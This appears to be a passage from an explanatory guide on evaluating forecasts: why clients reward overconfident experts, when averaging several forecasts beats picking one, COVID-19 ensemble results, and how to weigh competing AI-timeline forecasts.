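Armstrong reviewed studies of experts who predicted change and found that a little expertise helped, but more made hardly any difference. In one study, trainees and psychologists with doctorates listened to interviews and predicted how the clients would answer personality tests. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat undergraduates. In another, a Wall Street Journal editor with a reputation for predicting the stock market made 90 forecasts of changes in direction, and 45 were right. Armstrong advised hiring the cheapest expert or, better still, several cheap ones.

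Much of his evidence comes from share prices, which are unusually hard to predict. He accepted that the theory might not hold everywhere, and it does not hold for weather forecasting.

Armstrong's explanation for the demand is more widely useful. A client who hires the most prestigious expert can avoid blame when things go wrong. In a study of New York courts, judges accepted psychiatrists' opinions of which patients were dangerous in 87% of cases, although other research had found that psychiatrists couldn't predict dangerousness. Armstrong also describes six Michigan hospitals that commissioned forecasts of how many beds they would need. The administrators were satisfied with forecasts that matched what they already thought and ignored the rest. Their own estimates were higher than the experts' at five of the six hospitals, and the hospitals ended up with 50% too many beds. This partly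 contradicts the seer-sucker theory, because the administrators would apparently have done better to listen to the experts.

RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) quotes the economist Eric Falkenstein as saying that the real purpose of the economics department where he worked was to justify decisions that people had already made. This is only his account, and it covers a single department.

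Even users who do want accuracy may look for the wrong signs of it. Yates and colleagues (1996) found clear differences between how people judge the probability forecasts they receive and how formal scoring rates them. People cared whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, paid special attention to extreme probabilities, and wanted good explanations. How the researchers displayed the information also changed people's judgments.

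*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) tested whether people prefer extreme forecasters. In three experiments, students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who gave the chance that various shares would rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, whom they thought more knowledgeable.

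Suppose two advisers each forecast whether ten shares will rise, and seven do. One adviser gave every share a 70% chance and has a Brier score of 0.21. The other gave every share a 95% chance and has a worse score, 0.27. But both predicted that every share would rise, so a client who counts correct predictions sees seven for each and may choose the adviser who sounded surer.

The wording of the question matters too. Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015) quotes a study by Bagchi and Ince in which people rated a forecaster who gave a team a 70% chance of winning as more trustworthy and more thorough than one who gave it 30%. In a match that can't end in a draw, a 30% chance for one team is a 70% chance for the other, so the two forecasters are equally confident.

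*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* reports experiments in which overconfidence helped advisers sell their advice, and competing for customers made them even more overconfident. A user who invites five firms to pitch for a forecasting contract may therefore hear more exaggeration than one who approaches a single firm.

Honest forecasters don't necessarily lose clients, however. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" but didn't mind advisers who gave a probability or a range. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most people choosing between two advisers were inclined to pick the one who included the uncertainty. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, where both advisers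 gave probabilities and people preferred the more extreme ones. It suggests that a forecaster can say 70% and keep the client, provided they say it confidently, although they may still lose the client to a rival who says 95%.

### Why organisations rarely check

Hanson argues in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) that organisations show little interest in accuracy because they use forecasts for other purposes. He tried to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees would bet on sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but still weren't interested.

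He suggests several reasons. A manager who wants to start a project needs supporters, and a late change in the forecast could scare them off. If the project fails, people can use a record of ignored warnings to decide whom to blame. Managers may also want staff to think that a deadline is achievable but not certain, because that makes them work hardest, and an honest estimate of 5% or 95% would weaken that motivation. A public record of a leader's own forecasts could make the leader look less impressive.

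Hanson is explaining why his own product didn't sell, and he offers anecdotes instead of measurements. Companies may also have had a more innocent reason not to buy it, since better numbers wouldn't change decisions that are far from their thresholds. But his account fits the Michigan hospitals well. It also shows how a manager's interest can differ from the organisation's, because a forecast that would save the company from a bad project may be unwelcome to a manager whose career depends on that project.

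Users' interest in accuracy may not be enough to get forecasters publicly compared. In *Looking for a Good Forecast?*, Giberson points out that oil and gas companies have good reason to care about accuracy. They can also choose among many forecasting firms, whose clear numerical forecasts should be easy to score. Yet he still had to ask whether anyone had published a buyer's guide. Whoever compiled one would bear the whole cost, though every buyer would benefit.

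Hanson's remedy is for people to lose respect for anyone who makes a confident claim but refuses to bet on it. A single client can create a similar incentive by recording the forecasts it buys and telling suppliers that it will score those forecasts before renewing their contracts.

### What to ask a source

The best questions are those whose answers the user can check against a document.

- Who paid for this forecast, and what else could you earn from them? A consultant who will design the rail line if it goes ahead should say so in the report.
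- Did anyone else forecast this for the same client? If the client asked three firms and published one answer, the user should ask for the other two.
- What was your number before you saw the consensus or the client's own estimate? Dated drafts will show whether the forecast moved, and the forecaster can then explain why.
- What probability do you give your own headline figure? An economist who predicts 3% growth to get noticed would have to admit that 2% is more likely.
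- Can I see every forecast of this kind that you have made, including those for projects that nobody built? Nobody can score the forecasts for unbuilt projects, but if the firm has never produced a discouraging one, its encouraging forecasts mean little.
- Will you accept a fee that depends partly on a proper scoring rule? The amount at stake should be large compared with what the forecaster could gain from a convenient answer.

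Before a forecast arrives, users should also write down what they would do if it were higher or lower than they hope. If they would do the same thing either way, they may be paying for the forecast to justify a decision they have already made.

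## Should a user pick one forecast or average several?

The port in the earlier example had twenty wind services to choose from and no easy way to tell which was best. It could avoid the choice by averaging their forecasts. This would produce an aggregate forecast, which combines several forecasts into one, like the average of private-sector forecasts that Canada used for its budgets. Averaging usually beats picking a single source, but it helps less the more often the sources make the same mistakes.

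### Why averaging works

Suppose one economist forecasts 2% growth, another forecasts 4%, and growth turns out to be 3.2%. The first forecast is 1.2 points too low and the second is 0.8 points too high, so their average of 3% misses by only 0.2 points. If growth is 5% instead, both forecasts are too low, by 3 points and 1 point, and the average misses by 2 points, halfway between the two errors.

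Even in the bad case, averaging does some good. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, set out the identity behind this:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and the average forecast. When growth is 5%, the squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Each forecast is 1 point from the average, so the spread is 1, and the average has a squared error of 4. Because the spread can't be negative, the average is never worse than what a user should expect from picking one of the forecasters at random. This doesn't mean that users should look for wild disagreement, since a wild forecast increases the average squared error as well as the spread.

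To see how much several sources help, take n equally good forecasters whose errors are zero on average. Write s² for each one's expected squared error, and r for the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The sum of their errors has a variance of ns² + n(n − 1)rs², and dividing by n² gives the expected squared error of the average:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If s² is 1 and there are five forecasters, the result is 0.20 when their errors are unrelated and 0.68 when the correlation is 0.6.

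| Correlation between errors | 2 forecasts | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | No limit on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

With a correlation of 0.6, adding more equally correlated sources cannot bring the error below 0.60. For a user who already has five such forecasts, fifteen more would reduce the error only from 0.68 to 0.62. Adding a single forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others', perhaps because they use a different method or different data, would reduce it from 0.68 to 0.50.

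The formula also assumes that the forecasters have no shared bias. If each is 2 points too optimistic on average, averaging their forecasts does not reduce that bias.

### Can any economist beat the average?

Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020), in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, studied Bloomberg's surveys of forecasts for 14 American economic series, including jobs, inflation and house sales. They made 1,001 comparisons, each between one firm's record on one series and the simple average of all the firms' forecasts. After allowing for luck across so many comparisons, they found only one firm that was significantly better than the average on any series. When they left out records with fewer than 25 forecasts, they found none.

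The economists did have skill. On at least one series, 49 firms beat a simple model that forecasts each series from its own previous value. But they weren't detectably better than their peers' average. One firm did beat that average across many series in 2018, and a different firm did in 2019, so picking the 2018 winner wouldn't have helped in 2019.

A test that corrects for a thousand comparisons will miss modest advantages, so some of these economists may be more accurate than the average forecast. But if researchers with up to two decades of data can't identify them, a user with less data is unlikely to. Qu and colleagues advise decision-makers to use the average whenever they can, even if one forecaster has a good track record.

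However, the average was not much better than the typical firm, whose squared error was 10% to 30% larger for most series. If the firms were equally accurate, the formula would imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between their errors, which is plausible for people who read the same statistics and use similar methods.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari reached a similar result with 15,455 sets of forecasts from another survey of professional forecasters. The average forecast missed by 20%, compared with 22% for a forecaster picked at random and 15% for whoever turned out to be closest. A user could not have counted on the 15%, because nobody could have known in advance who would be closest. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari suspect that crowds owe their reputation partly to selective attention, because people repeat the stories in which a crowd was almost exactly right. They also doubt the usual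 explanation for crowds' accuracy, that individual errors cancel. If it were true, the crowd should do worse when its forecasts are lopsided, but they found almost no relation between lopsidedness and the crowd's error.

An average of forecasts can be less accurate than simply assuming that nothing will change. CFA Institute's *How to Beat the 2020 Year-End Forecasts* (2020) describes research by Oliver Hein and Markus Spiwoks on more than 150,000 forecasts of financial markets. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, but for share prices and interest rates, the no-change assumption was more accurate still. A user should therefore compare an average with a simple benchmark, as with any other forecast.

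### What should the user average?

One careless forecast can badly distort a mean. If five people forecast 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 23, the last perhaps due to a misplaced decimal point, the mean is 6.3 and the median is 2.2. The median is also always at least as close to the outcome as half of the forecasts, while the mean beat a majority of the forecasters in only 67% of Siqueira Neto and Fontanari's cases. The mean and median had almost the same average error, so the median's main advantage is protection against extreme forecasts.

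Averaging single-figure forecasts can hide how likely it is that a threshold will be crossed. Armstrong and Green criticise New York officials for choosing the snowfall forecast they thought best from three tested models before a big storm in January 2015. Averaging would have avoided the worst of the three errors. But suppose three equally credible models forecast 60, 50 and 10 centimetres, and a city should close its roads if more than 45 will fall. The average is 40, so a city using it would leave the roads open, although two of the three forecasts are above 45. The city should instead average the probabilities that the models give for more than 45 centimetres.

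Averaging probabilities can be too cautious when the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two doctors each examine a different scan, and each puts the chance of a disease at 70%. If half of such patients have the disease, each scan alone raises the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, and the two together raise them to 49:9, or 84%, provided the scans are independent evidence. If only 30% of such patients have it, the same two forecasts imply 93%. If 70% have it, neither scan has added anything, and the answer is still 70%. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) shows that when the evidence is independent in this way, the user needs only the forecasts and the base rate to combine the forecasts perfectly, but has to guess the base rate if it is unknown.

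Most forecasters of growth or elections share much of their evidence, so multiplying the odds like this would count that evidence repeatedly. A plain average is safer when the user doesn't know what the forecasters have in common.

### Averaging a few good judges

D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, found a small group of particularly bad economic forecasters, but little evidence that any of the others was better than the rest. This suggests dropping the worst forecasters and averaging everyone else.

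Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The wisdom of select crowds*, recommend ranking the judges by past performance or another sign of knowledge and averaging only the top five. In simulations and 90 existing sets of judgments, this was accurate across a wide range of conditions. Soll says the method is meant for cases with perhaps 30 to 100 people to choose from (quoted in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Duke's Fuqua School of Business). *Crowd Prediction Systems* also found that small groups of elite forecasters beat larger crowds, whether the forecasters traded in a market or stated their probabilities in a poll.

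These results fit the formula. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of fifty forecasts has an error of 0.61 and the average of five has an error of 0.68, so cutting the group from fifty to five adds little error. If each of the chosen five has an expected squared error 20% below the rest, their average has an error of 0.54, which is lower than that of all fifty. If the errors were unrelated, the same selection would be a mistake, because the average of fifty ordinary forecasters would have an error of 0.02 and the average of the five good ones 0.16. Averaging a select group also limits the damage if one of the five ranked highly by luck.

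### Why elaborate weights seldom help

Researchers have repeatedly found that weights estimated from past performance don't generally beat equal weights, even though it seems wasteful to give a good forecaster the same weight as a mediocre one. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. *The Simulacrum* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that errors in estimating the weights often cancel out the gain from using them.

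Using the best weights instead of equal ones can reduce the error only slightly. Suppose two forecasters' errors are unrelated, and their expected squared errors are 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give a combined error of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the best weights exactly would reduce the error by only 4%.

The user doesn't know the best weight and has to estimate it from past forecasts. A weight that is wrong by d adds 2.5d² to the error, so an estimate that is typically wrong by 10 percentage points is no better than equal weights. If errors are normally distributed, it takes about 23 past forecasts to estimate the weight that precisely. That is almost six years of quarterly forecasts, and by then one of the forecasters may have changed methods. With ten forecasters, the user has to estimate nine weights and allow for 45 correlations.

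*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that even a real advantage is hard to detect. Two combinations of the same forecasts mostly rise and fall together, and uncertainty in the underlying models can easily hide a difference due to the weights. A user may therefore never find out whether the elaborate weights helped.

Averaging the forecasts of the top five judges is a crude form of weighting that avoids most of this trouble. It gives equal weight to the best judges and none to the others, so the user only has to estimate who belongs in the group, as Huang, Broomell and Golman explain in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*. Individual weights make more sense when the record is long and the differences between judges are large, as in the method Herrmann applied to Goldman's problem.

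### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts and the CDC, the American public health agency, started collecting COVID-19 forecasts from many teams and combining them each week, which was an unusually public test of averaging.

A combined forecast did well at predicting COVID-19 deaths. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks. Each team gave ranges as well as single figures, and the score penalised ranges that were too wide or missed the outcome. The researchers divided each model's score by that of a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at the previous week's level, so lower was better. The combined forecast scored 0.61 and the best individual models scored 0.63 and 0.64, but nine models did no better than the baseline.

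The combined forecast ranked first less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time and was the only one to beat the baseline in every location. This consistency is more useful than an occasional first place to a health department that can't tell which model will be right next month.

Forecasts of cases were much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that only seven teams' models beat the baseline for states. The combined forecast was among the best, but it failed when cases were changing quickly. As the winter wave began in November 2020, its 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the states' outcomes, even one week ahead. After similar failures in later waves, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In most places, the last set it published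 missed the outcome at every horizon from one to four weeks.

The death forecasts had a milder form of the same problem. Models tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The combined four-week-ahead forecast had its worst week in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models did better.

Averaging couldn't fix these errors because most of the models were wrong in the same direction. Models that rely on the same recent data tend to miss a turning point together, so their errors are probably most correlated just when the user most needs them to differ. The American results resemble those in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, where the combined forecasts of deaths also did well but those of cases failed to beat a simple baseline three and four weeks ahead.

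From February 2021, the Hub also ran a combined forecast that selected and weighted models by their past performance. It predicted cases no better than the simple median did. Lopez and colleagues think this was because the models' track records were too short and teams submitted forecasts too irregularly.

One team beat the Hub's median for cases with a combination of three machine-learning models, whose weights it reset by hand every week based on the previous week's results. This is an exception to the rule about simple averages, though Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell whether the weights, the models or the data made the difference. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so a department that relied on it alone would have had to find another source just before cases surged.

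### When should a single source win?

Averaging a good forecast with a bad enough one makes it worse. If two forecasters' errors are unrelated, the plain average beats the better forecaster unless the worse one's expected squared error is more than three times as large. The limit falls as their errors become more alike:

| Correlation between errors | The better forecaster alone wins if the other's squared error is more than |
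|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 times as large |
| 0.3 | 2.1 times as large |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times as large |
| 0.9 | 1.1 times as large |

So the case for a single source is strongest when one forecaster is much better and the others add little that is different.

But the user has to know which forecaster is better, which can take hundreds of questions to establish. Suppose the two forecasters' expected squared errors are 1 and 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The average of their forecasts has an expected squared error of 1.17, so the better forecaster alone would beat it. But picking the wrong forecaster gives an error of 2, so picking is worthwhile only if the user is at least 83% sure of picking correctly.

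Relying on one forecaster can also be justified when that forecaster has information the others lack. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, one forecaster knows nothing and says 50%, while another already knows the outcome and says either 0% or 100%. Averaging them gives 25% or 75%, which has a Brier score of 0.0625, compared with a perfect score of 0 for the informed forecaster. This is the largest loss that a plain average of two forecasts can cause when one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more.

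When one forecaster knows everything another knows and more, the user should adopt the better-informed forecast, even if the other forecaster sounds more certain. Suppose a junior lawyer gives a case a 20% chance of success, and a partner who has read the same file gives it 70% because the partner also knows about a new witness. The client should use the partner's 70% unchanged, even though the junior's forecast is further from 50%, because the partner's already takes account of everything the junior knows. The client needs to know who has seen what, and can usually find out by asking.

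The case for using one forecaster alone is weaker when they simply have different data than when they know everything the others know. *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies* describes a model that uses data on how people in different American counties interact. On average over 14 forecast dates, the model beat the Hub's combined forecast three and four weeks ahead but not one or two weeks ahead. The model's own developers ran this short test. Even if the advantage is real, a user might do better to average the two forecasts than to replace one with the other.

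### Shared sources and chains of deference

Users often can't see how much their sources have in common. Some forecasters stay close to the consensus to protect their careers, and others copy a number because they have no time to work out their own, so ten forecasts may reflect far fewer than ten independent judgments.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that this had happened with AI timelines. Many people stated a date, but he thought few had worked one out themselves. If the dates all come from the same ten or so people (the number is Clarke's guess), anyone who treats them as independent will become too confident. The discussion may have changed since 2022, but the same problem can arise wherever people repeat each other's forecasts.

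Suppose ten people independently estimate when some technology will arrive, and each is typically wrong by 10 years. Another 90 people each adopt one of these estimates. Sixty choose the same famous researcher's, and the other 30 divide roughly evenly among the remaining nine. The average of all 100 answers will typically be wrong by about 6 years, because the famous researcher's estimate gets 61% of the weight. Someone who treated the answers as independent would expect an error of only about 1 year. Averaging just the original ten estimates would reduce the typical error to about 3 years.

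As a remedy, Clarke suggests that people say whose view they have adopted and ask others how they reached theirs. A user can then count each original estimate once. It also helps to ask for an adviser's number before revealing one's own. Soll, quoted by Duke's Fuqua School of Business, suggests that people who want to look prepared say they have an answer in mind but would like to hear the adviser's first.

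Some people who work on AI risk go further and argue that everyone should publish the view they formed without deferring to anyone, even if taking other people's views into account would make it more accurate. They reason that a person who keeps adjusting towards everyone else adds little that others can use, and ends up with beliefs they can't explain as well as the people who first held them. If everyone adjusts this way, the group may also produce fewer new ideas and copy one another's mistakes.

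This seems right for forecasts that other people will combine, but risky for making decisions. Someone deciding whether to start a PhD should use the most accurate forecast they can get, which will usually give other people's views some weight. They can publish their own estimate and state separately which forecast they would act on. Even if nobody consciously defers to anyone else, forecasts may not be independent, because people in the same community read the same essays and hear the same objections, so they may make similar errors.

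### Adjusting a borrowed forecast

The user usually has their own opinion, and adjusting a published forecast towards it amounts to taking a weighted average of the two. People tend to give their own opinion too much weight. In a typical experiment, participants estimate something, such as the date of a historical event, then see another person's estimate and give a final answer. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in 2000 that people moved only part of the way towards the advice, and later studies often found a shift of around 30%. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that this average combines people who moved with many who didn't move at all. When the two estimates are about equally good, moving halfway would usually be more accurate. People may favour their own estimate because they know the reasons for it but not for the other person's.

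Keeping 70% of the weight on the user's own estimate is even worse when the other forecast comes from a specialist. Suppose the published forecast has an expected squared error of 1, the user's own estimate has 4, and the two errors are unrelated.

| Weight on the user's own estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.25 |
| 70% | 2.05 |

Adjusting a forecast slightly toward the user's own estimate reduces its error, but giving that estimate 70% of the weight doubles the error. The small adjustment helps only because the user's errors are unrelated to the forecaster's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the user's own estimate is zero. A manager whose opinion comes from the same news that the forecaster reads is therefore better off using the forecast unchanged.

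Armstrong and Green advise decision-makers not to revise forecasts from proven methods, but evidence from companies suggests that this is too strict. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies, whose staff often changed their software's forecasts. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Reductions were much more likely to help than increases, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

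A likely reason is that people make large changes when they know something specific, such as a cancelled order, and small ones when a number just looks wrong to them. These were internal forecasts, but the same reasoning applies to borrowed ones. Private information justifies a change when the forecaster couldn't have known it and it would noticeably move the result.

The user should then change only the part of the forecast that the information contradicts. Suppose a parts maker plans on a trade body's forecast that sales will grow by 4%. A customer that accounts for 20% of its sales says privately that it will cut its orders by 30%. That cut will reduce total sales by 6 percentage points. The other 80% of sales should still grow by 4%, which adds 3.2 points, so the company should expect a fall of 2.8%. If it subtracted 6 from 4, it would expect a fall of only 2%, because it would still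 be counting growth from the customer that is cutting back.

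## What can be relied on when no track record exists?

Users can score, weight or correct forecasters only after some of their forecasts have come true or failed. By most definitions, AI has not yet matched human professionals, so no forecast of when it will do so has proved right, and the event can happen only once. A student deciding whether to start a PhD, or a government deciding whether to build training colleges, can't wait for the outcome, so they have to judge AI timelines on other evidence.

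### Is the disagreement about the event or the world?

Metaculus publishes the pooled forecasts of its volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to far exceeding human abilities within a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's newest figures.

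| Source and date | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One AI system passes a long conversation test, assembles a model car, and does well on exam and programming questions | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | It happens before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely | 2050 |
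| The same survey, superforecasters | The same | The same, also 80% likely | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | The same | 35–65% before 2028 |

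The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that the event happens this century. If that is 80% likely, the overall chance of the event by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The conditional forecast reaches 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% sometime in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because the medians of two separate answers don't combine exactly.

Comparing one group's forecasts on different questions shows how much definitions matter. Metaculus also asks about a "weakly general" AI system, which has to pass easier tests. In July its forecast for that system was August 2028, four years earlier than for the harder version, with a similar number of forecasters on each question. Even an AI that met the harder definition might not be able to do most people's jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that this definition requires robotics, which is lagging,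 but not the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

Comparing different people's answers to the same question shows how much they disagree about the world. The panel forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. A few years ago, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a median of 2027 for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. More recently, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

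So different definitions can easily account for several years of the difference between forecasts, but people picturing much the same event can still be almost two decades apart. The gap of more than 20 years between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel is therefore probably mostly a disagreement about what will happen, not about definitions. Part of the gap arises because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while the panellists could allow for that, and because the panel answered six months earlier, before a report that persuaded several forecasters to bring their dates forward.

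### Do near-term results favour either side?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared superforecasters with experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, it also aimed to find out whether people's short-term accuracy is linked to their long-term forecasts, which cannot be checked soon.

Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 of 172 questions that the organisers have scored, but their long-term views differed widely. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Near-term accuracy didn't track long-term views at the group level, so it can't show which group to believe. A small survey of AI forecasts also found that people with earlier and later timelines scored about the same, though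 a survey that small would miss a modest difference.

The tie is less surprising given that the 38 questions included ones on bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. Someone who is good at forecasting solar capacity may know little about AI. A person could also forecast every AI benchmark correctly and still think extinction very unlikely, because extinction depends on what AI systems would do with their abilities and how people would respond.

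Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on three standard tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The newer expert panel made the same mistake, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

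Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

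Todd includes his own mistakes. He forecast that AI would score 32% on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. He thinks he went wrong because progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one.

If other forecasters did the same, their many misses are largely one mistake about one trend, and are weaker evidence of general overcaution than their number suggests. Most of them were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. There is good reason, then, to move the panels' dates earlier when estimating when AI will pass a test, but much less reason to do so when estimating when it will change the economy.

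### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

The AI Futures Project at first seemed to have made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027* contains many dated numbers, which the project used to estimate how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. If a measure rises by some amount in 12 months in the scenario but takes 16 months in reality, reality is moving at 75% of the scenario's pace.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, whereas the plain average of the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. In August, after dropping some older predictions and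 adding newer data, the group estimated 70% to 90%.

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. The measure closest to the scenario's central claim, how much AI was speeding up AI research, was at only 17% of the predicted level. A defender of the scenario replied that AI companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss, had since exceeded the prediction.

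As of early 2026, AI progress had been faster than the expert panel had forecast but slower than *AI 2027* had forecast. By November, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In less than a year, the scenario had gone from much too fast to slightly too slow on closely related measures.

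The new result is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. The estimate also covers only one company.

### Explicit reasoning

When forecasters publish their reasoning, users can see what would have to be wrong for the forecast date to be wrong. A good example is *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which uses a simple model to forecast when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

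The model starts with how much AI speeds up engineers now. If they work u times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is u − 1. The model assumes that this gain doubles every d months until engineers work 20 times as fast, which takes

d × log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months.

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u and 5 months for d, which give 21 months. The table shows the results for other inputs the group discusses.

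| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The 3.5 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The range from 1.04 to 1.2 comes from a METR study, and METR considered it too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. A user who can't forecast AI progress can still see that these inputs move the date by more than two years, and that even the low estimates don't push it far into the future. Someone defending a date like 2050 would have to reject the doubling itself, for example by arguing that the last few tasks will be far harder to automate.

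However, explicit reasoning can make a forecast look better supported than it is. The AI Futures Project also made forecasts from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they conceded that they might have subconsciously picked ones that confirmed their existing views. Less than three months later, METR reported an acceleration that had a probability of under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

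That failure is also an argument for publishing the reasoning behind a forecast. The group had to explain publicly why its model was wrong, but someone who had only said that AI was "probably coming around 2030" could have moved the date without anyone noticing a mistake.

### Predictions that can fail soon

People who disagree about the long term can look for nearer events they also disagree about. In a Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 participants disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers they expected would most change their minds.

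Such a question is useful only if the rival views imply different answers. Suppose a user thinks an early and a late timeline are equally likely. If some AI achievement has an 80% chance of happening by the end of next year under the early timeline and a 20% chance under the late one, seeing it happen should raise the user's belief in the early timeline from 50% to 80%. If the chances are 60% and 50%, seeing it happen should raise that belief only to about 55%.

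When the expert panel's spring survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. This was strong evidence that both groups had underestimated the pace of progress, but it gave no reason to prefer either group, because their forecasts were nearly the same.

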